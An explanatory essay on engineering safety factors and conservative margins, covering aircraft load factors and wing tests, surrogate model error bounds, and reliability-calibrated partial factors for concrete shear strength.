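# Safety factors and conservative margins as compensation for model uncertainty

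## What safety factors and margins are, and how models go wrong

Engineers usually make a structure stronger than their calculations require, partly because loads and materials vary and partly because the calculations may be wrong. People have probably built this way since they first put up houses, but Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates the practice of expressing this reserve as a number to around the second half of the nineteenth century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term "safety factor" comes from an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

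A safety factor is the ratio by which a design must exceed the calculated demand. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 must, according to calculations, carry twice the heaviest load it will meet in use. A safety margin is the difference designers keep between a predicted value and the value at which failure occurs. One example is the minimum distance controllers keep between aircraft in flight. Both require a failure threshold, which is the value of the measured quantity beyond which the system counts as failed.

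### One steel bar

A steel bar hangs from a ceiling and holds up a machine. The heaviest expected load is 50 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of five tonnes. The bar has a cross-section of 400 square millimetres, and its steel begins to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, so the bar yields at 400 × 250 = 100,000 newtons, or 100 kN. If permanent stretching counts as failure, 100 kN is the failure threshold. A required safety factor of 1.5 gives a design load of 1.5 × 50 = 75 kN, which the bar can carry without yielding. The safety margin is 100 − 50 = 50 kN. The required factor accounts for 25 kN of this margin, and the designer could give up the other 25 kN by choosing a thinner bar.

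Engineers define "margin" in different ways. *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review by Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), gives the aerospace convention, in which "margin of safety" means the allowable load divided by the design load, minus one. For the bar, that is 100/75 − 1, or 0.33. Many textbooks in other fields leave out the design load. They divide 100 by 50 to get a safety factor of 2, then subtract one to get a margin of 1. The same bar therefore has a margin of 50 kN, 0.33 or 1, depending on the engineer's training. The plain difference, 50 kN, is the easiest of the three to apply to quantities other than loads.

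Engineers multiply factors together when they have more than one reason for doubt. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article for people who build their own aircraft, suggests an extra factor of 1.25 when the engineer has only typical strength figures for a material and no guaranteed minimum, and gives 1.33 as an example of a factor for uncertain loads. Applying both to the bar gives a total factor of 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.33, or about 2.5. This raises the design load to 125 kN, so the same bar now fails the check.

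This kind of analysis is conservative, meaning that any error overstates the danger. The engineer assumes the heaviest load, the weakest batch of metal and a method of calculation that errs towards early failure. These assumptions add weight and expense. Kitplanes points out that they also stop the calculation from predicting the load at which the part will break, which can then be found only by testing a part until it fails.

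### What the reserve has to absorb

According to Hansson's summary of standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors compensate for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. These fall into three groups, which differ in how much we can learn about them from data.

Testing can measure the natural variation in loads and materials, but it provides too little data about the extremes. Suppose that tests on many bars show an average strength of 100 kN with a standard deviation of 10 kN. Two standard bell-like curves, the gamma and the lognormal, fit such results about equally well, and both put the chance of a bar weaker than 90 kN at about 16 percent. For a bar weaker than 50 kN, the load it has to hold, the gamma curve gives about 3 in 10 billion and the lognormal about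 3 in a trillion. Engineers could not afford enough tests to find out which is right. Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers use safety factors even against dangers that they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities.

Model error is the difference between what a model predicts and what the real system does when the model's inputs are correct. Its systematic part is called bias, which engineers estimate by comparing predictions with experiments. A known bias does little harm. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives the example of a model whose predictions are always 10 percent too low, so the analyst raises them by 10 percent.

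A model's error is harder to estimate outside the validation domain, the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with the real system (or with a more detailed model). The National Research Council gives the example of a simple model of gravity and air resistance. Experimenters time a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball as they fall from heights of up to 60 metres, adjust the model to fit, and then use it to predict the drop time of a softball from 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the tested balls, which gives the prediction some support, but its surface is different and no ball was dropped from above 60 metres. According to the council, how far to widen the error band to account for these differences is an open research question. In practice, engineers often rely on judgement. NASA (2026), in a draft handbook on models and simulations,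 defines a "model uncertainty factor" for this purpose as an adjustment, added or multiplied, based on past experience rather than data.

The last group consists of mistakes and events that nobody thought of. Drivers with better brakes have sometimes driven faster or braked later, which no brake test would have revealed. We have no records for estimating how often unimagined failures occur, and Hansson adds that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. Probabilistic design, which aims at a stated chance of failure (often expressed as a reliability index), addresses part of the problem. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design* includes model error among the uncertainties that probability theory can treat quantitatively, which is reasonable where measurements exist. For dangers without meaningful probabilities, Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should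 probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors remain indispensable and that the two methods complement each other.

Raju and colleagues intend the factor to cover less, namely uncertainties in how engineers analyse a structure and ordinary variation in material and workmanship. They say that it does not account for uncertain external loads, major material flaws or poorly understood ways of failing, several of which are on Hansson's list. A reserve of 50 kN can physically absorb errors from any source, so the dispute is about which ones a designer may rely on it to cover. The stricter reading looks wiser, because any reserve used up by one error is unavailable for another. If the bar is 20 kN weaker than its nominal strength and the load is 20 kN heavier than expected, only 10 kN remain for a crack that an inspector missed.

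### Surrogates and their fidelity

People often use a simpler model, called a surrogate, in place of a more complex model or system, called the original.

Suppose the computer model of the falling bowling ball is so slow that analysts can run it only 20 times. They vary the drop height and the assumed strength of gravity across the runs, then fit a statistical model to the results. They use this statistical model to predict the results at settings they haven't run and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The National Research Council calls this kind of model an emulator, and it is used to save computing time. The emulator only approximates the computer model, which itself only approximates the real drop.

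With neural networks, the motive for building a surrogate is more often interpretability. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trains a linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs, to reproduce the outputs of a network that predicts a number. The formula is an interpretable surrogate because a person can see from its weights how much each input counts.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the original. The usual measure in a case like this is R², the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes R² on artificial inputs scattered around each test case, then averages the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a surrogate must also predict what the network would do if one of its internal activations were set to a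 chosen value. Fidelity then depends on how much the surrogate's answers differ from the true ones over a distribution of such questions.

All of these figures depend on the inputs or questions used to calculate them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore defines fidelity on a stated "use set". It advises researchers to report the fraction of test cases where the local fit is acceptable and to flag regions where a surrogate for the whole domain is unreliable. In engineering terms, this means reporting the validation domain.

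"Fidelity" has a second meaning that causes confusion. In the National Research Council's glossary, a simulation model's "level of fidelity" is the amount of detail in it, and a detailed model can still predict badly. A model that is faithful to a network can also be inaccurate about the world. In the experiments of *Faithful to What?*, linear surrogates matched networks closely but missed what made the networks better predictors than simple models. In several cases, the surrogates did substantially worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

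### What a bounded error proves

A surrogate can nevertheless support a firm conclusion about its original. Write *f* for the original, *s* for the surrogate, *D* for a set of inputs and *T* for the failure threshold, with higher values more dangerous. Suppose two things hold for every input *x* in *D*:

|*f*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *e*  and  *s*(*x*) ≤ *T* − *e*.

Then *f*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x*) + *e* ≤ *T*, so the original does not exceed the threshold anywhere in *D*. The number *e* is a worst-case bound, a limit that the error does not exceed on any input in a stated set. It is also the margin required between the surrogate's output and the threshold.

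Suppose a slow simulation computes the peak temperature inside an electronics cabinet, and the electronics fail above 100 °C. A fast surrogate is within 5 °C of the simulation across a stated range of operating conditions, and its highest prediction in that range is 92 °C. The simulated temperature therefore never exceeds 97 °C. If the surrogate's highest prediction were 97 °C, the simulated temperature could be as high as 102 °C, so we couldn't conclude that it stays below 100 °C.

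The argument is useful because the second condition concerns only the surrogate. Nobody can run the slow simulation at every input, but the maximum of a simple formula is often easy to find. The first condition is harder to establish because it is a claim about the original simulation at inputs where nobody may have run it. It is also slightly stronger than the argument needs, since only underestimates are dangerous. A surrogate that predicts temperatures 30 degrees too high wastes money on cooling, and one that never predicts too low is conservative and needs no margin for its error.

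If we know only an average error of 5 degrees instead of a worst-case bound, the surrogate could be off by 4 degrees in 950 of 1,000 test conditions and by 24 in the other 50, since (950 × 4 + 50 × 24)/1,000 = 5. In one of those 50, the surrogate might read 88, more than 5 degrees under the threshold, while the simulation gives 112. R² would still be high, at about 0.95, if the simulated temperatures had a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The average error limits how often errors can exceed a given margin, but it can't show that they never do. The largest error among the 1,000 tests can't show that either, unless those conditions make up the whole domain.

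If the simulation can also be 4 degrees below the cabinet's true temperature, the two errors add up, and a surrogate reading of 92 allows a real temperature of 92 + 5 + 4 = 101. The margin is then one degree too small to protect the electronics, even though it was large enough to cover the surrogate's error relative to the simulation.

Worst-case bounds of this kind exist for some machine-learning models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Emine and colleagues for shrinking an ensemble of decision trees, a predictor that pools the outputs of many small flowcharts. The algorithm searches for an input on which the small and large versions disagree, adds it as a constraint, solves again, and stops when no such input is left. The smaller ensemble then gives the same classification as the original on every possible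 input. Such bounds are less established for the internal workings of neural networks. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) set a research goal of guaranteed bounds on the influence of whatever an interpretation leaves out, but they allow that the result may be diagnostics rather than guarantees.

### Four questions to ask of a margin

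The National Research Council holds that anyone who calls a model "validated" must specify a quantity, an accuracy and a domain. A claim about a margin needs much the same details and one more, as the steel bar illustrates.

The bar's margin applies to the load, in kilonewtons, at which the steel yields. Kitplanes specifies that each margin belongs to one load condition, one place on a part and one way of failing, so the bar's 50 kN is not evidence about the bolts that hold it up.

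The bar's factor of 1.5 covers ordinary variation and some error in the stress calculation. It covers an uncertain load only if the designer has added a factor for that, or is willing to rely on the same margin for load errors as well.

The size of a safety factor may come from a proof, from measured scatter, or from custom. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes how toxicologists take the dose at which animals show no ill effect and commonly divide it by 10 to allow for differences between animals and humans, then by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A dose of 50 milligrams that is harmless to animals becomes an acceptable dose of half a milligram for people. Clausen and Cantwell point out that better knowledge can increase these factors as well as reduce them. If research shows that a substance affects humans far more strongly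 than rats, the first 10 was too small.

Raju and colleagues require a safety factor to hold for the life of the system, so it has to allow for materials that degrade in service. A change in use can eliminate the margin much faster than rust can. If the bar stands on the floor and supports the machine from below, the steel is as strong as before, but a round bar of that cross-section, two metres long and free to pivot at both ends, bows sideways and collapses at about 6 kN.

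## The 1.5 load factor in aircraft structures

In the United States, federal rule 14 CFR 25.303 requires designers of large passenger aircraft to use a safety factor of 1.5 unless another rule gives a different figure. They multiply the "limit load", the highest load they expect the structure to meet in service, by this factor to get the "ultimate load".

Up to limit load, an aircraft's structure may flex but must spring back without harmful permanent bending. At ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load, it may stay bent but must hold for at least three seconds without breaking. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) compares American and European regulations. For aircraft above six tonnes, the American ones set the limit load for manoeuvres at 2.5 g, where the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight. Ultimate load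 is therefore 3.75 g. Boeing simulated the same load in a test of its 777X, according to the journalist Dominic Gates, who gives the maximum in normal flight as 1.3 g, about a third of what the structure must withstand.

### How the number came about

In the early 1920s, designers of American military aircraft worked to a fixed breaking strength for the start of recovery from a dive, the final pull-up, and inverted flight. They could not yet predict aerodynamic loads accurately, and nobody had to inspect an aircraft for permanent bending after a hard flight. The NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen give the nominal "factor of safety" as 2.0 in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. Aircraft engineers often took this factor to mean the ratio of ultimate load to the largest probable load.

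French and German engineers had measured loads in flight by 1914, and the German rules based on those measurements included a factor of about 2. The lower factor of 1.5 followed American tests of a Fokker fighter in 1921 and again in 1923–24, described by Ebner, in which an accelerometer recorded about 8 g as the aircraft pulled out of a dive. The authorities then asked for fighters that could take up to 12 g, and 12/8 is 1.5. The US Air Corps wrote 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. One motive was uniformity, since until then each type of aircraft had its own load factors.

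The evidence for the 1.5 factor was that aircraft whose strength came to about 1.5 times limit load were flying safely. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) states that statistics could not support the number at the time. Nobody derived it from a target failure probability, as writers of building codes later did with some of their factors.

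Raju and colleagues instead trace the number to 17ST, a common aluminium alloy of the period, which they say broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to yield. A part made of such a metal that does not yield at limit load can carry about 1.5 times that load before it breaks, so it would have met the factor without extra material. Zipay and colleagues reject this account and reproduce a 1940 table of materials in which the ratio is 1.72 for plain 17ST sheet and about 1.3 for a widely used steel. A later alloy, 24ST, comes close at 1.55, but the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began using that alloy. The table seems to rule out a derivation from one metal, although the rough match with 24ST may have made the number easier to accept.

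The safety factor in German rules varied between 1.8 and 2.0 from 1926 to 1945, and Britain kept a factor of 2.0 until 1936. The higher factor did not necessarily make German aircraft stronger, because German rules also assumed smaller loads. For very heavy aircraft, Ebner multiplies the German factor of 1.8 by a limit load of 2.0 g and gets 3.6 g, which is 4 percent less than the American 3.75 g. Safety factors can therefore be compared only together with the loads they multiply. Ebner calls both the factors and the loads "empirical quantities" with hardly any physical significance.

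### Which errors the factor covers

Engineers have used the 1.5 factor for nearly a century without agreeing on its purpose. Raju and colleagues and Zipay and colleagues, all writing for NASA, hold opposite views on the two largest items.

| Source of trouble | Ebner | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads above those expected | covered | covered | not covered |
| Errors in stress analysis | covered | not covered | covered |
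| Scatter in material strength | covered | not covered | ordinary variation only |
| Parts thinner than assumed | covered | covered within drawing tolerance | ordinary variation only |

Zipay and colleagues say the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, bending above limit load that could endanger the structure, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysts assumed. They deny that any of it is available for mistakes in the structural analysis. They argue that the factor predates digital computers and finite-element programs (which divide a structure into small pieces and solve for the forces in each), so nobody can have meant part of it to cover these tools' errors. This argument is not very persuasive, because engineers in the 1930s had cruder methods of calculation and needed more protection from errors in them, and Ebner's 1957 list of the factor's purposes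 explicitly includes errors in determining stresses.

Zipay and colleagues have a stronger practical argument. Designers already apply a statistical allowance for materials before the factor. If the factor saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, Zipay and colleagues regard that as luck. An analyst who relies on the factor to excuse a rough calculation is using strength that a pilot may need in a storm. Read this way, "not covered" means that engineers should not count on the factor to absorb analysis error, even though it may in fact absorb a good deal of it. Engineers can calculate how much it absorbs.

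### A simulation of aircraft design

*Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* (Acar, Kale and Haftka, 2004) treats the factor of 1.5 as one of several protections against both errors and natural variation. It calculates that the factor alone corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding conservative material values and certification tests lowers the calculated probability to about 1 in 10 million. The actual rate of structural failure in airliners is lower still, at around 1 in 100 million per flight segment according to *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006). The 2004 paper suggests that cautious load specifications and duplicate load paths may account for the remaining difference.

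The method is easiest to follow in a later version, by Acar, Haftka and Kim, in *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*. They separate errors, which affect every aircraft of a given model, from variability, which differs from one aircraft to the next. A wrong load calculation is an error, and a slightly weak batch of metal is variability. They consider one small piece of structure and let each error fall anywhere between fixed bounds, with equal probability:

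- 10 percent either way in the calculated load;
- 10 percent in predicting when a structural element fails, and another 10 percent for the structure as a whole;
- 3 percent in thickness and 1 percent in width.

If a company makes all five errors at their full size in the dangerous direction, its part has only 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 / (1.10 × 1.10) = 0.71 of the cross-section it should have, and the safety factor falls from 1.5 to 1.07. A factor of 1.5 therefore covers the worst combination of these errors but leaves only 7 percent for all the variability, which Acar and colleagues put at a standard deviation of 8 percent for material strength and 10 percent for loads.

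Designers add margin by using a metal's "B-basis" strength instead of its average strength. They can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of samples exceed the B-basis value. With 50 samples and 8 percent scatter, it is about 87 percent of the average. Acar and colleagues subtract another 5 percent for cautious habits in design offices. For the unlucky company, these two allowances raise the average part's actual strength from 1.07 to about 1.30 times limit load.

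The simulation repeats this for many imaginary companies. For each company, it draws a set of errors and then the variability of individual aircraft in the fleet. Each company breaks three structural elements in the laboratory, uses the results to correct its strength prediction, and redesigns the part if the correction is large. Finally, the company loads the finished structure to 1.5 times the calculated limit load and abandons the design if the structure breaks.

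About 4 percent of designs fail this last test. Those that pass have an average failure probability of 0.63 in 10,000, compared with 0.69 in 10,000 for structures of the same weight that skip it. The three earlier element tests reduce the probability more. Without them it rises to 0.93 in 10,000 at equal weight, and a company would need 1.67 percent more material to make up the difference. All these probabilities are high for airliners because Acar and colleagues assume that every aircraft meets limit load during its life. The earlier paper *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (Acar, Kale and Haftka, 2007) ranks reducing the errors above certification testing, and certification testing above an additional load factor.

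So the factor absorbs analysis error, provided the errors are about as large as Acar and colleagues assume. They based the error bounds on engineering judgement because published data on such errors are rare. The simulation includes no company whose strength prediction is wrong by 30 percent, and it leaves out fatigue and corrosion. Full-scale tests give some idea of how large the errors are in practice.

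### Wings loaded until they broke

Boeing tested the wings of its 777 to destruction on 14 January 1995. Aviation Week reported that the test lasted two and a half hours and bent each wing about 25 feet (7.6 metres) before both snapped under a load of 500,000 pounds, as forecast. They broke at 154 percent of the maximum expected load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. The requirement was 150 percent, so Boeing had predicted the strength well and used little surplus metal.

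Airbus did slightly worse with the A380 in 2006. The aircraft's wing was supposed to hold 1.5 times limit load but failed at 1.45, as AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* reported. It broke between the inner and outer engines after bending more than 24 feet. The design analysis had therefore overestimated the wing's strength by at least 3 percent. Airbus promised "refinements" but ruled out a redesign. According to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*, engineers from Airbus and the European and American regulators would review the failure and decide on the changes before the aircraft could be certified.

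The A380 result shows that, for errors in predicted strength, practice follows Zipay and colleagues. The certification rule requires the wing to hold the full 1.5 regardless of errors in the analysis. If the factor were meant to cover errors in stress analysis, Airbus could have argued that 1.45 was enough because a 3 percent error was what the factor was for.

Strength tests don't reveal errors in the predicted load, because the test engineers apply 1.5 times the calculated limit load. If that calculation is 10 percent too low, the test load is also 10 percent too low, and a weak wing can pass. The 1.5 factor then has to cover the error in flight.

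Boeing's 787 shows how large an error in a strength model can be. In May 2009, engineers bent the wings of a test airframe just past limit load, and layers of carbon fibre began to separate where the wings join the body. Boeing's finite-element models had not predicted this, according to Aerospace Testing International. The analysts had expected the joint to survive 1.5 times limit load, but it was damaged at little more than 1.0 times, an error of about a third of the predicted strength. The comparison is loose because damage is not the same as collapse. Boeing blamed manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design. The company cut away material at the ends of the stiffening rods and added fittings in 34 places, and the airframe passed its test at 150 percent of limit load in March 2010.

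The 787's wings were the first that Boeing built from composites for an airliner, so its analysts were working partly outside the range in which their models had been validated. Mark Jenks, Boeing's head of development for the aircraft, had acknowledged before the test that the company was "lower on the learning curve" with composites than with metal. In Air & Space's *Then & Now*, Jenks describes the basis of certification as "analysis supported by test". Sensors on the wing measure how far the material stretches, and engineers compare the readings with the model's predictions, so they can use a test to correct the model even when nothing breaks.

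### Flights beyond limit load

Aircraft do occasionally exceed limit load in service, and Zipay and colleagues list cases in which the aircraft survived and others in which it did not. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled into a spiral dive over Michigan, lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded the airframe's speed limit. It landed in Detroit with substantial structural damage, and all 89 people on board survived. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. It withstood forces of up to 5 g, well above the 3.75 g in the earlier example. Its weight may be part of the explanation, since a lighter aircraft puts less force on its wings at the same g. Most parts are also stronger than their B-basis values.

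Other aircraft broke up in flight, including a BOAC Boeing 707 that met gusts far above its design limit over Gotemba, Japan, in 1966. In 1981 a tornado destroyed a Fokker F28 near Rotterdam, killing 17 people. In 1991 a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, opened by accident on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight. The aircraft disintegrated over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board.

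The list is a collection of striking cases, so it doesn't show how often the factor saves an aircraft, and Zipay and colleagues give no measured load for most of the flights. It does support their claim that pilots sometimes need the reserve for events that designers didn't include in the limit load. If Airbus had left the A380's wing at 1.45, a gust at 1.47 times limit load could have broken it, while a wing that met the 1.5 requirement would have held.

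### Larger factors for untested structures

Testing every part of a spacecraft is often impractical, so engineers have sometimes used a larger safety factor instead. Skylab's untested launch shroud had a factor of 3.0 on breaking strength, and the untested metal parts of the Hubble Space Telescope had 2.0. Zipay and colleagues trace the habit of using 2.0 to the early Space Shuttle programme, when some Air Force payloads needed modifications after passing tests to ultimate load. Engineers agreed to accept the modifications by analysis alone if they showed a factor of 2.0. Engineers then began using the same factor for structures that had never been tested.

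NASA rejected this practice in its requirements for the later Constellation programme, which state that there is no such thing as an "analysis-only" factor and that engineers have to decide each case separately. The reason, according to Zipay and colleagues, is that a high factor can't make up for a wrong understanding of how forces travel through a structure. Raju and colleagues are more open to the idea and recommended that NASA study whether untested hardware needs higher factors.

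The 787 joint gives a rough idea of how much a larger factor would have helped. If Boeing had designed the joint to 2.0 with the same faulty analysis, and strength had grown in proportion, the damage would have begun at about 1.33 times limit load instead of just above 1.0. The joint would have been safer in ordinary service but would still have fallen short of 1.5. To reach 1.5 with that analysis, Boeing would have needed a factor of about 2.25, which it could have learned only from the test.

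Weight limits how far designers can raise the factor. Zipay and colleagues estimate from a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950 that structural weight grows as the factor to the power 0.604. By that estimate, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.25 would make the whole structure about 28 percent heavier.

Some aerospace engineers hope to certify aircraft by simulation, without the final tests. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) proposes replacing "arbitrary safety factors" with margins calculated from the uncertainties in the analysis. It predicts that many of the necessary improvements in simulation will take years. For a joint like the 787's, engineers would also need to estimate an error that Boeing's analysts were unaware of.

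## Concrete shear strength and factors calibrated to a target reliability

Writers of building and bridge codes have gone further than aircraft engineers in calculating safety factors from uncertainties. The Eurocodes, ten European standards for load-bearing structures, include a target probability of failure, and committees can adjust the factors until typical designs meet it.

Concrete slabs are a hard case for this method. A heavily loaded slab can fail in shear, breaking along a slanting crack that opens near a support. Beams usually contain steel links that cross such cracks, but floors, slab bridges and tunnel roofs often have none. Engineers can predict bending failure from well-established physics, but for shear without links they have relied on a formula fitted to test results, so much of the uncertainty about a slab's strength comes from model error.

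### From a limit state to a partial factor

Let *R* be the resistance of a part, meaning the force it can carry, and *E* the load effect, meaning the force that the loads produce in it. The limit state function is

*g* = *R* − *E*,

and the part fails when *g* is negative. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so engineers treat both as random variables and calculate the probability that *g* falls below zero.

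Suppose that steel bars have an average strength of 100 kN with a standard deviation of 10 kN, and that the load averages 50 kN with a standard deviation of 7.5 kN. Strength and load are independent and normally distributed. Then *g*, the strength minus the load, averages 50 kN and has a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5 kN. Zero lies 50/12.5 = 4 standard deviations below the average. This number is the reliability index, β, and a β of 4 means a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000. For distributions of other shapes, engineers calculate the failure probability and then look up the β that would give the same probability on a normal curve.

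The Eurocodes' usual target is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or about 7 failures in 100,000. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) reports that the target rises to 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and drops to 3.3 where it would matter less. Vrouwenvelder adds that the standard does not indicate whether cost or human safety determined these numbers.

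Few designers calculate β. They divide the strength by one factor and multiply the load by another, called partial factors because each covers part of the uncertainty. Code writers can derive these factors from the most probable combination of strength and load at which the part fails. For the bar, that combination is a strength and a load of 68 kN each. The strength is then 3.2 standard deviations below its mean (100 − 32 = 68), and the load is 2.4 standard deviations above its mean (50 + 18 = 68).

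The 3.2 is β multiplied by 0.8, and the 2.4 is β multiplied by 0.6. Each multiplier, written α, measures how much its quantity contributes to the total uncertainty. It is 10/12.5 = 0.8 for strength and 7.5/12.5 = 0.6 for load.

Designers normally start from a "characteristic" strength that 95 percent of bars exceed, here 83.6 kN. The partial factor for strength is then 83.6/68 = 1.23, and the one for the average load is 68/50 = 1.36. A designer who applies both factors finds that the bar just passes, and has met a reliability index of 4 without calculating a probability. Since a code can't list a different α for every structure, the Eurocodes assume 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for loads.

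### Model error as a random variable

Engineers usually predict a part's strength with a formula rather than by testing identical parts. The formula has its own error, which they measure by breaking many specimens and dividing each measured strength by the predicted one. *Uncertainty in Resistance Models for Steel Members* (Nadolski and Sykora, 2014) treats this ratio as a random variable that multiplies the formula's result.

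The mean of the ratio shows the bias. A mean of 1.15 indicates that specimens were on average 15 percent stronger than predicted, so the formula is conservative on average. The scatter is usually given as the coefficient of variation, *V*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the ratio follows a lognormal distribution, the partial factor needed for model error is

(1/mean) × exp(α × β × *V*).

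With a mean of 1, α = 0.8 and β = 3.8, the exponent is 3.04 × *V*. The factor is about 1.36 for a scatter of *V* = 0.10 and about 1.84 for *V* = 0.20, so doubling the scatter more than doubles the extra strength required, from 36 to 84 percent. Dividing by the mean accounts for bias, so a formula with *V* = 0.10 and a mean of 1.15 needs a factor of 1.36/1.15 = 1.18.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, list the model errors they assume for common types of failure. With these values, the formula gives a wide range of factors, even without accounting for variation in materials.

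| Type of failure | Mean of actual/predicted strength | *V* | Factor for model error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel in bending | 1.15 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Concrete in bending | 1.03 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| Masonry | 1.16 | 0.18 | 1.49 |
| Concrete in compression | 0.97 | 0.14 | 1.58 |
| Pile foundations | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.84 |

When material strength also varies, the total scatter is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two scatters. A model scatter of 0.20 and a material scatter of 0.15 combine to 0.25, which requires a factor of 2.14. Calculating a full factor for each source and multiplying them, as in the homebuilder's method for aircraft parts, would give 2.90. The smaller factor is enough if the two errors are independent, because a bad prediction and a bad batch of material then seldom coincide.

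The calibrated factor depends on which tests are used. Nadolski and Sykora report one set of 12 steel beams with a mean of 1.19 and a scatter of 0.023, from experimenters who tried to minimise disturbances in their tests. Canadian data collected over 80 years for a similar type of bending show a mean of 1.10 and a scatter of 0.11. The formula gives a factor of 0.90 for the first set, which would let designers count on more strength than the model predicts, and 1.27 for the Canadian data, which are closer to site conditions.

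Nadolski and Sykora also limit the result to its validation domain, the range of materials and shapes in the database. Specimens that didn't fail in shear don't count, because a beam that broke in bending is no evidence about a shear formula. Errors that no test in the database could reveal need a separate margin, like the one nuclear engineers add in criticality calculations.

### Two shear formulas and 744 tests

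Eurocode 2, the standard for concrete, predicts the shear strength of a slab without links as

0.18 × *k* × (100 × *ρ* × *f*)^(1/3) × *b* × *d*.

Here *f* is the compressive strength of the concrete, *ρ* the proportion of lengthwise steel, *b* the width, *d* the depth down to the steel, and *k* a correction for size. The units on the two sides don't match, as is common in formulas fitted to data. For a strip of slab one metre wide and 300 millimetres deep to the steel, with 1 percent steel and concrete of 40 newtons per square millimetre, the formula gives a shear strength of about 335 kN. The designer divides this by a partial factor of 1.5 and may assume a strength of 224 kN.

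Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, examined whether a factor of 1.5 is enough. They took 744 laboratory tests from a database compiled by an American and German committee. They compared each measured strength with the predictions of the Eurocode formula and a newer formula from Model Code 2010, which the International Federation for Structural Concrete wrote as a model for future standards.

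They then set up 15,120 design situations for the Eurocode formula, varying the depth, concrete, amount of steel and combination of loads, including traffic, snow and wind. For each one they chose a trial factor, worked out the largest load the code would allow, and calculated the reliability index of a slab under that load. A computer program adjusted the factor to minimize the squared differences between the indices and the target, giving more weight to situations with common load combinations. The target was 4.7 for a single year, which the Eurocodes treat as equivalent to 3.8 over 50 years.

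The optimal factor for the published Eurocode formula was 1.80. The actual factor of 1.5 is 17 percent lower, which Slobbe and colleagues round to "about 20%". With a factor of 1.80, the designer of the example slab could count on 186 kN instead of 224.

The short formula for model error gives almost the same answer, 1.81. This is partly coincidence, because the full calculation also includes the scatter in concrete strength, dimensions and loads. But model error generally accounted for more than 90 percent of the resistance side's influence on the result, so variation in the concrete had little effect, even though the 1.5 is officially a material factor for concrete.

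For their main comparison, Slobbe and colleagues multiplied each formula by a constant, chosen so that about 95 percent of members would be stronger than the result, and then calibrated the safety factor. The optimal factors were 1.53 for Eurocode 2 and 1.36 for the Model Code. The constant doesn't change how strong the slab has to be. For Eurocode 2, multiplying by 0.85 and dividing by 1.53 has the same effect as dividing by 1.80.

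| | Eurocode 2 | Model Code 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of measured/predicted strength | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Coefficient of variation, *V* | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Constant in the modified formula | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Optimal factor, modified formula | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| Optimal factor, original formula | 1.80 | 1.27 |

The Model Code formula has the larger bias, with specimens on average 34 percent stronger than predicted, but it needs the smaller factor because its predictions scatter less. A constant can correct a known bias, whereas scatter requires a lower design resistance. At the same target reliability, the Model Code formula gives design resistances about 13 percent larger on average, which saves material without making the slab less safe.

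This gain applies to concretes of ordinary strength. When Slobbe and colleagues included stronger concretes, of 60 and 80 newtons per square millimetre, the optimal factor for the modified Model Code formula rose from 1.36 to 1.50. The formula predicts an abrupt drop in strength at 70 that does not occur in real concrete. As a result, reliability differs sharply between slabs on either side of 70, and a single factor has to increase for all of them to bring the less reliable group closer to the target. A local fault in a model can therefore make designs more expensive across the model's whole range.

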